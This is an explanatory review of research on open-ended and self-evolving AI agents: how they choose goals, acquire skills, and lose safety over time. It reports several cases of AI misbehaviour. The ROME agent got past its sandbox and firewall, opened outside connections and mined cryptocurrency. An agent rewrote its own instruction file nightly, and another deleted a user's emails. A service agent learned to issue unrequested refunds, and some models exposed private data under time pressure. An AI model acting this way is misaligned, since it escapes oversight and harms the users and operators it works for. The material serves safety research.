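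The researchers chose this episode because it was a good one. The same agents also jumped to conclusions. One decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was aerodynamic, although the simulation had no air. The discovery still matters to anyone supervising such an agent, because a list of its abilities based on the designers' own knowledge of the world would have omitted the mid-jump throw.

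### Projects, experiments and philosophy

A year before the island study, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents only a memory they could write to and search, and a way to message a human operator, who answered when asked. The agents had no body and no world to act in. The prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each of six models had three runs of ten cycles, and the output of each cycle became the input to the next.

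Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In the first, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In the second, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the third, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
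| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent chose to study ant colonies and invented a variant of a routing algorithm in which ants also leave "negative pheromones" as warnings. It wrote pseudocode, analysed a toy version mathematically and produced a simulation script. It couldn't run code, so it checked the script by reasoning through it and found four bugs. A Gemini agent tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator, but instead it read its notes about itself, and it recorded the failed prediction as an exciting result. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship with every plank replaced is the same ship, then moved on to Gödel's theorems and then to theories of consciousness.

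This pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the seven project runs had fallen at random among the eighteen, the chance that they would include all six GPT-5 and o3 runs is about 1 in 2,650. Any of fifteen pairs of models could have stood out in this way, but the chance that at least one would is still below 1%. This calculation depends on how the runs were sorted, which involved some judgement. Szeider also kept the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, close to zero, and this could have made repeat runs look alike. But Grok ran at exactly zero and still showed a different pattern each time, so a low temperature doesn't by itself explain the consistency of the others.

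In the eighteen runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools, tried to keep itself going beyond the end of a session, or wrote anything negative about existing in short, disconnected cycles. The agents could have asked the operator for more capabilities, so the absence of requests carries some weight. The absence of attempts to persist carries less, because an agent that can only edit a memory store and send messages has few ways to try. Ten cycles is also a short time. Agents with more access, such as those in the island runs before the sandbox, did go outside the world they were given.

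### Choosing potions

Nobody left people on the island for thirty hours, so the list of activities is hard to compare with anything. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller setting that allowed a comparison with people. It converted a game that 175 people had already played into text and ran each of five models on it fifty times. One of the five, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate human participants.

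The player is an apprentice alchemist with six potions to choose from. Some need two ingredients in the right order and some need four. The recipes are fixed but hidden. After twelve practice rounds with assigned potions, the player plays 144 rounds, each time picking a potion, guessing its recipe and finding out whether the guess worked. The player then has to make every potion in an unannounced test. People got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so they learned any beyond the first one or two mostly because they wanted to.

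The goal-variety column below is the entropy of a player's choices,

$$H = -\sum_{g=1}^{6} p_g \ln p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of rounds spent on potion $g$. It is zero for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who spreads choices evenly over all six.

| Player | Success at chosen potion | Share of easy potions | Goal variety | Score on surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
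| People | 40% | 61% | 1.67 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 62% | 1.51 | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 0.12 | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 88% | 0.20 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 62% | 0.12 | 16% |
| Centaur | 26% | 63% | 1.41 | 17% |

In the free rounds, when players chose their own goals, GPT-5 succeeded more than twice as often as people did, but it then did about a third as well as they did on the test. In a typical run, it found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knew exactly one of the six recipes would get. People failed more during the free rounds because they kept moving on to potions they couldn't yet make. Many of them later cycled through the recipes they knew, as if rehearsing.

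In all fifty runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually kept choosing it without ever finding the recipe. Its 62% for easy potions resembles the human figure only by accident, because it mostly reflects which potion came first. In a second game, in which players fill nets with one kind of sea animal and may switch to another, it dropped its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs. It is hard to call these selections choices, because they mostly stayed the same whether the attempts succeeded or failed.

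Molinaro and colleagues describe the drop after high success as a sign of reward hacking. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt asked the model to create potions, and creating the same potion 130 times meets that request. The only reward it could have cheated to get was the message that the flask had filled. A fairer description is that GPT-5 treated success as the point of the game, while people treated the game as something to figure out, though neither had been told which it was.

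Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, rotated through the potions as they did, and learned nearly every recipe. But it rarely worked through possible recipes in a fixed order, which people often did. Its runs also varied less than people's did. Every model, including Gemini, differed more from the person most like it than people differed from one another.

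The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. When they asked the models to reason step by step, GPT-5's success rose to 99% and its test score to 32%, but its variety fell further, to 0.04. Telling the models to answer as a university student earning course credit changed little. Replacing the potions with nonsense words didn't help much. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original browser version that people had played. It chose easy potions 93% of the time and scored 18% on the test.

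These results matter for OMNI and similar methods, which use a language model instead of a person to judge what is interesting. A model may be able to describe what people find interesting and still not pick goals the way people do. The choice of model also makes a large difference, and designers can't assume that a newer version will behave like Gemini.

### Agents that mostly read

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models, most of them small or a generation old, in a simulated office. The agent got a folder of files from a public service, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals, containing problems it could have fixed. In three-quarters of the 2,400 runs, the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want."

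About 97% of the open-ended runs included reading the records, but 80.3% were idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. Another 18.7% produced a document or a self-chosen task. The agent spent more than a quarter of all turns in the experiment re-reading files. When the prompt asked the agent to summarise the files, 86% of runs produced something, though in half of them the agent never opened the records it was supposed to summarise.

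In a third of the open-ended office runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% of runs in an otherwise similar sandbox with no office records. The agent apparently treated a folder of budgets as someone else's work. The island looks more like a playground, with loose cubes, a tower to climb, and commands for picking up, placing and throwing objects, which lend themselves to building and basketball.

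### Disposition or echo

What an agent does when left alone may show a stable tendency that the model brings to any setting. Or the agent may be acting like a curious character because its prompt described it as curious.

The island study offers considerable support for the second reading. On their page of recordings, Cloos and colleagues describe the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal", but the disposition came from a text file. The file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and included the line "You're becoming someone." The main instructions called the agent "a being living in your world" and told it to embody the character in the file. Given these instructions, it is not very surprising that the agent explored, or that it announced its findings with enthusiasm and with swearing, which the file permitted.

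Prompts that set no task often contain this sort of hint. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied groups of agents in a shared world. Its default prompt stated that they had no set goal, then listed things they might do, including exploring, cooperating and fighting. Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own actions had first asked the operator about its purpose and learned that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free. It then chose emergence as its first topic. Nachkov and colleagues found that their small agent looked through its files only when the system prompt encouraged exploring, and even then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

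To test how much this text mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the character file and with instructions cut to a couple of lines about the workspace and how to reach the world. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full text about curiosity to five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Those agents did much less than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time tidying their notes or resting.

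This is the best evidence for a disposition, but it's weaker than it sounds. Five runs can only reveal a large difference, and the researchers counted activities from a fixed list, so they might have missed a change in how eagerly or how well the agents played. The stripped-down agents still had templates for their memory files, which included instructions to record techniques and test hypotheses. They presumably still got the message to continue "doing whatever you want to do" each time they stopped, since the other settings stayed the same. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents ran in their own companies' coding assistants, which have different built-in instructions, so the model was not the only thing that changed. The comparison within the Claude family avoids that last problem, and in it Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play.

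The judge was also a Claude model, Claude Opus 5, which rated the runs for self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe and loosely held goals. To reduce bias, the researchers removed the models' names, gave the judge worked examples of high and low scores, and told it to count only actions in the world, not talk. Even so, a Claude judge may find Claude's way of narrating an activity easier to recognise as play. When Szeider asked six models to rate the apparent inner experience in one another's transcripts on a ten-point scale, GPT-5 gave its own runs an average of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same runs 7.3. Play is easier to observe than experience, so the island scores are probably much more reliable than those ratings. The tower counts and memory tests don't depend on a judge's judgement.

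Other experiments support the first reading, up to a point. Kozachek and Srivastava found that behaviour varied more between models than between prompts. The models most likely to produce something in the empty sandbox were mostly the same ones that did so in the office (a rank correlation of 0.79), but a model's tendency to read before acting was only weakly related across the two settings (0.19). In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of speakers talked without a set topic, and each model's conversations tended to drift towards the same subjects, with some overlap between models. Several models from different companies ended up in mystical or symbolic exchanges. Asking a model to be curious also seems to have a limited effect. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports modest gains from a general instruction of this kind and larger ones from a concrete instruction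 to investigate every file.

A disposition that a model shows in one setting may vanish in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed all four signs of play in the island experiment, but in the potion game it kept picking the first item on the list. Each decision in the potion game was a fresh request for a single number, with the history pasted in above it. On the island, the model could write out its thoughts, keep notes and see the results of its actions in a changing world. So it makes little sense to ask how curious Claude Sonnet 4.5 is without specifying the setup it runs in.

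The two readings overlap, because a disposition may itself echo the text a model was trained on. Szeider thinks the most plausible source of the behaviour in the eighteen runs is training on human writing. Later training can also change how a model behaves without a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in text worlds without a task and measured how much of each world they discovered. After further training on completing tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B covered 18.8% on average, down from 28.5%. If that holds for larger models, the usual way of making agents more useful may also make them less inclined to explore.

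A stricter view is that none of this is curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that present agents explore only because their outputs are partly random, and that the word should be kept for systems that come up with what to investigate and change what they encode about the world as a result. The island agents partly meet this definition. Agent 1 thought of its own question about the mid-jump throw, designed a test that could have proved it wrong, and recorded what it learned in notes that changed what it did later. The underlying model did not change. Agent 1 therefore meets the full definition only if its notes count as part of the agent, and for an owner they probably should, since the agent acts on them.

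The readings call for different changes in practice. An owner who wants a quieter agent can edit the prompt if the behaviour is an echo of it, but needs another model if the behaviour is a disposition. The five runs without the character file suggest that deleting a line about curiosity would not have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from playing. Removing the automatic message to continue probably would have, because the thirty hours of apparent initiative also depended on a program that kept the agent from stopping.

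None of these settings gave an agent much opportunity to do harm. The island reset every hour, and the potion game contained only potions. In the simulated office, attempts to probe the limits of the environment made up 0.7% of turns and were mostly reasoning about blocked software. Cloos and colleagues say that agents should not improvise on roads or in factories, and that play requires an environment built for it. On the island, an agent that throws a rock as hard as it can to see what happens gets a supply of free cubes. In a room with a window, it would throw the rock for the same reason and could break the glass.

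## How agents acquire skills, and when these go beyond what designers specified

A household robot that opens a locked cupboard once may have been lucky. Before calling this a skill, an owner could check three things. The robot should be able to reuse what it learned, either on this cupboard or on a similar one. It should do better on a new attempt than it would have without the experience. Its performance should also fall if someone removes what it stored.

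Deleting what an agent has stored shows whether that material affected its performance, which can also improve for other reasons. If the owner had oiled the latch, for example, deleting the robot's notes would make no difference. One island agent built fewer towers without its notes about the rock, so those notes held a skill. Another built taller towers after the researchers deleted a note, so that note held a mistake the agent had been reusing.

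Gao and colleagues set different conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. The changes must come from the agent's own experience and must last, and the agent needs some way to start learning by itself. An agent that is trying to improve can meet all of these conditions and still get worse, so whether it is self-evolving is a separate question from whether it has acquired a skill.

### Four places to keep a skill

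A skill can sit in an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe changes to all four with a single rule. Let $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$ stand for the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. An attempt at a task leaves a trajectory $\tau$, which is the record of what the agent observed and did. It also produces some feedback $r$, either from the environment or from the agent's own assessment. The agent then updates itself:

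$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r).$$

The new components are a function of the old components, what happened, and how well it went. One update may change a single component and leave the others alone. Shao and colleagues give examples of existing systems that work on each one:

| Component | System | What it does with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent | Finds the steps where recent attempts went wrong and concentrates its training on them |
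| Memory | AgentNet | Saves successful and failed attempts, and puts the relevant ones in the prompt for a new task |
| Tools | Alita | Packages programs it wrote during one task as tools for later ones |
| Workflow | AFlow | Searches through possible arrangements of steps, written as code, using feedback from running them |

Designers usually choose $f$ to make the agent perform as well as possible over a series of tasks, but they don't write the components it produces. After a thousand tasks, those components depend on a thousand trajectories. Each update also builds on the last, so an early mistake can affect what the agent learns much later.

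The rule has no separate term for whether people approve of a technique. If the robot forces the latch with a knife and the feedback records only that the door opened, the robot will learn to force latches. The owner's disapproval can affect the update only if it becomes part of $r$.

### Programs that an agent writes and reuses

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe a well-known early example of a skill library in *Voyager*. They had the language model GPT-4 control a character in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The prompt gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed each task itself, based on the character's possessions, surroundings and past failures. In a desert, for instance, it might choose to collect sand and cactus before iron. It then wrote a program to carry out each task.

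The first version of a program often failed. In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after an error message it made a wooden axe instead. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the character had completed the task. If so, Voyager saved the program in its library, indexed by a numerical representation of its description. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, Voyager moved on to another one. For each new task, Voyager looked up the five most relevant programs and gave them to GPT-4, which could use them in a longer program.

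Wang and colleagues tested whether the skills were reusable by moving the character to a new world with an empty inventory and assigning it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds that successful attempts took.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
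| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The agent without a library still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, so the library mainly saved time and added little to what the agent could eventually do, presumably because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about Minecraft in training. In the original world, the library made hardly any difference at first, when it was nearly empty. Stone tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without.

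Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, another agent, which had failed all 12 attempts without it. With the library, it succeeded in four. If the library had made no difference, all four successes would have come from the attempts that used it about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence, but it fits what one would expect of skills written as programs, which an agent can use without having practised anything. A supervisor who knows everything an agent has practised may therefore still not know its skills if it uses another agent's library.

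### Learning without an answer key

Minecraft reports errors and shows what the character is carrying, which makes success fairly easy to check. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which an agent gets a task description but no worked solutions or tests. The agent decides what to learn, but people still set its goal by assigning the task.

The agent searches public documentation, code repositories, papers and websites for knowledge to put in the skill and facts it can check results against, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset. It then writes one to four skills, while a separate session of the model turns the checkable facts into tests. The agent tries the skills out, reads a diagnosis of any failures and revises, for up to three rounds. If it seems to have failed because it didn't know something, it searches again. Yan and colleagues kept the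 real tests hidden until the skills were finished.

On SkillsBench, a collection of tasks from eleven fields, skills the agent taught itself raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5% to 43.6% and that of GPT 5.2 from 25.0% to 42.1%. Skills written by people did only slightly better, bringing the two models to 44.5% and 44.8%.

Simply writing something down as a skill is much less useful. When Opus wrote skills in one pass from its existing knowledge, its score fell slightly, to 23.9%. An earlier method, AutoSkill, reduced GPT 5.2's score from 25.0% to 11.2%. The resulting files were reusable, but they fail as skills because on average they didn't improve performance.

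The same problem occurs in OpenSkill. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, Opus scored 81.6% without skills and 82.7% with OpenSkill. With web search and self-made tests switched off, the skills it wrote lowered its score to 74.5%. Most of the benefit of searching and testing on this test came from preventing that drop.

The self-made tests are only a rough guide. Yan and colleagues compared them with the real tests in 84 cases. The agent's work passed its own tests in 58 cases, but in 25 of those (43%) it scored zero on the real tests. The two kinds of test agreed 60.7% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right 51.2% of the time. Yan and colleagues consider the self-made tests accurate enough to guide skill writing on their own. The higher scores support that, but an owner who treated a pass as proof that a skill works would often be wrong.

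The agent mostly tested for the right things. In a sample of 15 tasks, a language model acting as judge found that the agent's own tests covered 120 of the 135 purposes of the real ones. But a test can have the right purpose and still be too lenient, and extra practice against such tests can make the skill worse. On SocialMaze, the score fell from 82.7% to 78.0% when the limit on rounds of revision was raised from three to ten, apparently because the later revisions fitted the skill to the agent's tests at the expense of the task.

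### Moving a skill into the weights

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, built checks on usefulness into the learning process. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks that included WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The method works like this:

1. The agent trains with ordinary reinforcement learning until it has enough successful attempts to learn from.
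2. It summarises its own successes as short skills, each of which has a strategy and a description of when to use it. A skill might be to filter products by the strict requirements before comparing the optional ones.
3. It attempts the same task several times with the relevant skills in its prompt and several times without them. The system retires skills that keep making results worse and promotes those that help.
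4. Further training makes the agent more likely to take the helpful actions without the skills in its prompt. The system then discards the whole collection.

The estimated benefit of the skills used on a task is the difference in average return between the two sets of attempts,

$$\Delta = \bar R_{\text{skill}} - \bar R_{\text{base}}.$$

Each skill has a running score $u$, which the system updates after every such comparison:

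$$u \leftarrow \alpha u + (1-\alpha)\Delta.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the past counts. All the skills in the prompt share the same $\Delta$, so a useless skill that often appears with a good one also gets credit. The score can distinguish them only if one sometimes appears without the other.

On WebShop, the agent succeeded in 80.5% of tasks with its skills in the prompt and 71.9% when the researchers withheld them, so 8.6 percentage points of its performance depended on having the skills written down. After the final stage, it succeeded in 81.3% of tasks without written skills, compared with 72.8% for reinforcement learning alone.

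Once a skill is in the agent's weights, the agent is simpler to run because it doesn't have to look anything up. But a supervisor can no longer remove the skill by deleting the agent's notes. The only way to remove it may be to restore an earlier copy of the weights, which would also erase everything else the agent had learned since. So if deleting an agent's notes makes no difference, the notes may have been useless, or the skill may already be in the weights.

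### Unforeseen, unwanted and untested

A system's specification is what its designers wrote down or tested about what it should do and be able to do. People who complain that an agent has gone beyond its specification may mean that nobody predicted the new skill, that somebody objects to it, or that nobody has checked it. These complaints often apply together, but one can apply without the others.

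The researchers didn't foresee the mid-jump throw on the island because they didn't know their world allowed it. But nobody had a reason to object to it, and the agent had already tested it in its own experiments.

A skill can also be unwanted even though people foresaw it and tested for it. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. A designer who has read this can test for the problem by putting the vacuum in a room with a known amount of dirt. If the vacuum collects more dirt than the room contained, it has collected some of the dirt more than once.

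A skill can be of the kind its designers intended without being independently tested. Suppose a company uses OpenSkill to produce a skill for analysing a public dataset, which is the kind of skill the system was designed to write. Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests to run at the end, so the company has only the agent's own tests to rely on.

The right response depends on whether a skill is unwanted, untested or unforeseen. Even if designers predict an unwanted skill, they still have to change the reward or limit what the agent can do to prevent it. An untested skill may need only a good test. An unforeseen skill won't be on anyone's checklist, so people will find it only by looking at what the agent does.

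Whether a skill is unwanted also depends on who is judging it. A robot that can open any medicine bottle would please an owner with arthritis but worry the parents of a toddler. Even a complete list of new skills would miss anything the agent has lost while learning, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### What the developers of ROME found

In *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team describes an unforeseen, unwanted and untested behaviour that arose while it was training ROME, its agent for programming and other computer work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

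The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then checked the training records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a connection to an outside computer that can let outsiders past a firewall. It also diverted some training hardware to mining. The tasks had not called for any of this, and the agent didn't need it to complete them.

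The agent was supposed to run in a sandbox. The team's sandbox software, ROCK, gives each task its own isolated environment and can restrict its network access, but whatever limits were in force at the time did not contain the traffic. The team learned of the problem from a general-purpose firewall rather than from its training curves, which track task performance and could have looked normal.

The logs are good evidence of where the traffic came from, but weaker evidence of why the agent produced it. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they served some other purpose. That purpose is hard to see, because ROME's programming tasks came with tests of whether the code worked, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't make code pass a test. The agent may instead have been trying out commands like those its underlying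 model had seen in training data. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to the model from before reinforcement learning and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

The mining is not yet a demonstrated skill by the three tests at the start of this section. The agent did it more than once, but the report does not compare later attempts with earlier ones or give results from removing anything the agent had learned.

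The team responded by creating training tasks with security traps, such as a chance to take a shortcut by editing protected system files, along with examples of safe behaviour. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, because the developers reported unauthorised connections and misuse of their hardware but did not report that the model had copied itself elsewhere.

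### Why designers have only indirect control

ROME's developers wanted a good programming agent and rewarded it for completing tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues describe two ways such a plan can go wrong. The explicit incentives a designer builds into the algorithm may not match the designer's ideal objective, which implicitly includes not causing harm. If the process produces agents that can learn, they will also have their own incentives, which may not match the ones in the algorithm.

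Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, whose explicit incentive is survival and reproduction. It produced humans, whose desires used to lead reliably to reproduction but who now use birth control. They think this was a good outcome, because much of what people value, including art and justice, would disappear if people did nothing but maximise their number of descendants. But a designer who had set up evolution to get efficient reproducers would have lost control of the result.

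In most machine learning, designers reward what they want fairly directly. A designer who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about which conditions will lead to something interesting. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. They illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and whom they may tell, and progress suffers.

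They didn't claim to know whether this tension could be resolved, but they suggested experiments to find out how predictable open-ended systems are. One was to run a system for a while, make several copies, and see how far the copies diverge. The island study later did something similar with thirteen agents that started identical. Almost all learned to make new cubes, but fewer than half learned the mid-jump throw. Someone who had watched twelve of the agents could have predicted some of the thirteenth's skills reasonably well, but not all of them.

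### Whether a safety certificate must expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the tension mathematically to argue that safety work has to come before open-ended agents are deployed. They start with a system that produces a sequence of artifacts $A_1, A_2, \dots$, which could be behaviours, programs or scientific discoveries. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts has a predictive state $M_t$, and $L_t(k)$ is the observer's average error in predicting a later artifact $A_k$.

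Two definitions, which they adapt from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, say what makes the system open-ended. It is novel if an observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always face some later artifact that is harder to predict than a given earlier one:

$$\text{for any } t < t' \text{ there is some } t^* > t' \text{ with } L_t(t^*) > L_t(t').$$

It is learnable if an observer who has seen more of the history predicts better:

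$$L_{t'}(t^*) < L_t(t^*) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < t^*.$$

The next premise concerns harm. Each artifact does some amount of harm $h \geq 0$, and its estimated risk at time $t$ is the harm an observer would expect on the basis of what is known by then, $R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$. The observer certifies an artifact as safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

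$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \; R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

An open-ended system can produce an artifact that passes a safety assessment today and later produce one that carries too much risk. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single assessment at deployment cannot establish such a system's safety, so people have to keep assessing it for as long as it runs.

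A simple test of the argument is a point on a line that moves one step left or right at random every second. The best prediction of its future position is its last observed position, and the expected squared error after $k$ seconds is $k$. An observer who looks away at time $t$ therefore has an expected squared error of $t^* - t$ at time $t^*$, which grows without limit, so the system is novel. An observer who keeps watching until $t'$ has the smaller error $t^* - t'$, so the system is also learnable.

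The point never causes harm, so the condition for failure is never met. Novelty and learnability therefore don't imply that certificates fail. Sheth and colleagues describe a parallel formula for alignment with human values as "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", and the same is true of the formula for harm. The argument also needs the premise that less predictable artifacts are more likely to be harmful. This is plausible for a system that makes biological discoveries, one of their examples, and much less so for one that writes poems. Whether it holds depends on what a system can affect, which the two definitions leave out.

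There is also something odd about the condition for failure. Both risks in it are estimates by the same observer at the same time $t$. That observer can already tell that the later artifact is too risky, and would simply limit the certificate to the earlier one. A more dangerous case is one in which today's observer approves of the later artifact and a better-informed observer would not:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \leq \epsilon < R_{t'}(A_{t^*}).$$

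The firewall alerts at Alibaba were a surprise of this kind. ROME caused them while working on assigned tasks with rewards that people had chosen, so a system doesn't have to be open-ended to cause such a surprise.

Learnability offers some protection against surprises. Somebody who checks the random point every second is never off by more than one step, however long it has been moving. If the observer certifies only one artifact ahead at a time, the millionth certificate can be as reliable as the first. But the observer has to keep up. If the system produces a thousand artifacts between inspections, the expected squared error grows from one to a thousand. The definition also guarantees only that the observer improves with experience, and the observer may still not be good enough to spot a dangerous artifact.

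A system that must wait for inspection produces less, which is one source of what Sheth and colleagues call the "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. They claim that improving any two of these necessarily makes the third worse. That seems too strong, because a faster inspection tool could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive.

If nothing an agent does inside a sandbox can cause more harm than $\epsilon$, the risk stays below the threshold for every artifact, including those nobody could have predicted. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes while methods of oversight mature. But the sandbox has to contain the agent, which ROME's did not. The artifacts also have to stay inside, and people usually build open-ended systems to use the results. Once an engineer installs a program the agent wrote, the sandbox no longer limits what that program does. Somebody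 still has to inspect whatever leaves the sandbox, although that may be a small fraction of what the agent produces.

Strictly speaking, the argument applies only to systems that never stop producing novelty. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and point to incidents with existing agents as early signs. In one, an agent built on the popular OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after the software compressed the agent's memory to save space and dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation first. This was a serious failure, but it had little to do with novelty, since an agent that did the same job every day could have failed in the same way.

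A better example is another OpenClaw incident, in which an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that defined its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. By then, a safety check from the first day would have been out of date. But the file was ordinary text, so anyone who looked at it each morning would have seen the new lines.

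Ecoffet and colleagues describe two attempts to steer living things. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with an existing problem, but the toads didn't solve it and did enormous ecological damage. The breeders could look at every generation and decide which foxes would have offspring, whereas the toads bred without supervision and nobody could take them back. An agent that learns in a sandbox, with people reviewing each new skill before it goes into use, is more like the foxes. But unlike a fox's tameness, which is easy to see, a skill that training has moved into an agent's weights may not be visible until the agent uses it.

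## Whether agents stay safe as they teach themselves

A customer-service agent can learn to give away the company's money even if nobody attacks it or trains it to misbehave. Suppose it keeps a log of what it did for each customer and how the customer rated it. Refunds usually get five stars, and explanations of the returns policy get three. When a customer asks, "What is your exchange policy?", the agent looks up similar cases, finds the action with the best ratings and issues a refund the customer didn't request. Shao and colleagues saw an agent do this. They call the general problem misevolution, meaning self-evolution that departs from what people intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

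The log in this example is accurate, but the agent draws the wrong lesson from it. Most refunds go to people with faulty goods, who have good reason to be pleased, so the ratings don't show that a refund is the best answer to every question. The ratings also leave out what refunds cost the company. More experience won't correct this mistake, because each unnecessary refund is likely to earn another five stars.

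The habit can form suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Someone inspecting the agent at round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse. However, ten queries is a small test, and other agents may change at other times or not at all.

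### Faults that come from somewhere else

A self-evolving agent collects the examples it learns from, and its designers have limited control over what it collects. Misevolution therefore differs from an attack, in which an outsider tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or plants false entries in its memory. It also differs from deliberate harmful fine-tuning, in which people choose the bad examples. In research on "emergent misalignment", for example, researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

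Some faults were there from the start, and the way to rule them out is to compare the agent with a copy that has not learned anything. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, write this as

$$J_{\text{safe}}(\mathcal{A}_K) < J_{\text{safe}}(\mathcal{A}_0),$$

where $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of tasks an agent handles safely, $\mathcal{A}_0$ is the agent before it learns and $\mathcal{A}_K$ is the same agent after $K$ updates.

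The comparison matters because agents are far from perfectly safe to begin with. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, without any self-evolution, in workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request. In one, an agent at an overwhelmed hospital has fallen behind on summarizing patient records. It has a tool that would speed up the work by uploading files to an outside service, but this would expose private data. On average, the models took a risky action of this kind in 20.9% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B.

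Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic value misalignment, meaning that an agent working in a harmless situation violates ethical norms because of its own reasoning rather than an attack or malfunction. The term implies more than they measured. They had a language model build each scenario around a particular temptation, so 20.9% isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It's also unclear whether the actions reveal the models' values. When the researchers described the risky actions to GPT-4.1 and asked whether they were ethical, it approved 3.25% of them, yet it took such actions in 20% of scenarios when it was the agent. In most of the failures the researchers read, the agent had recognised the competing considerations and put speed or convenience first.

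### Training on its own puzzles

Shao and colleagues tested four models that had trained on their own puzzles with Absolute Zero, and one trained with AgentGen, which invents environments and planning tasks. All five became less safe. The researchers also repeated the Absolute Zero training on two models, measuring safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually over 200 steps.

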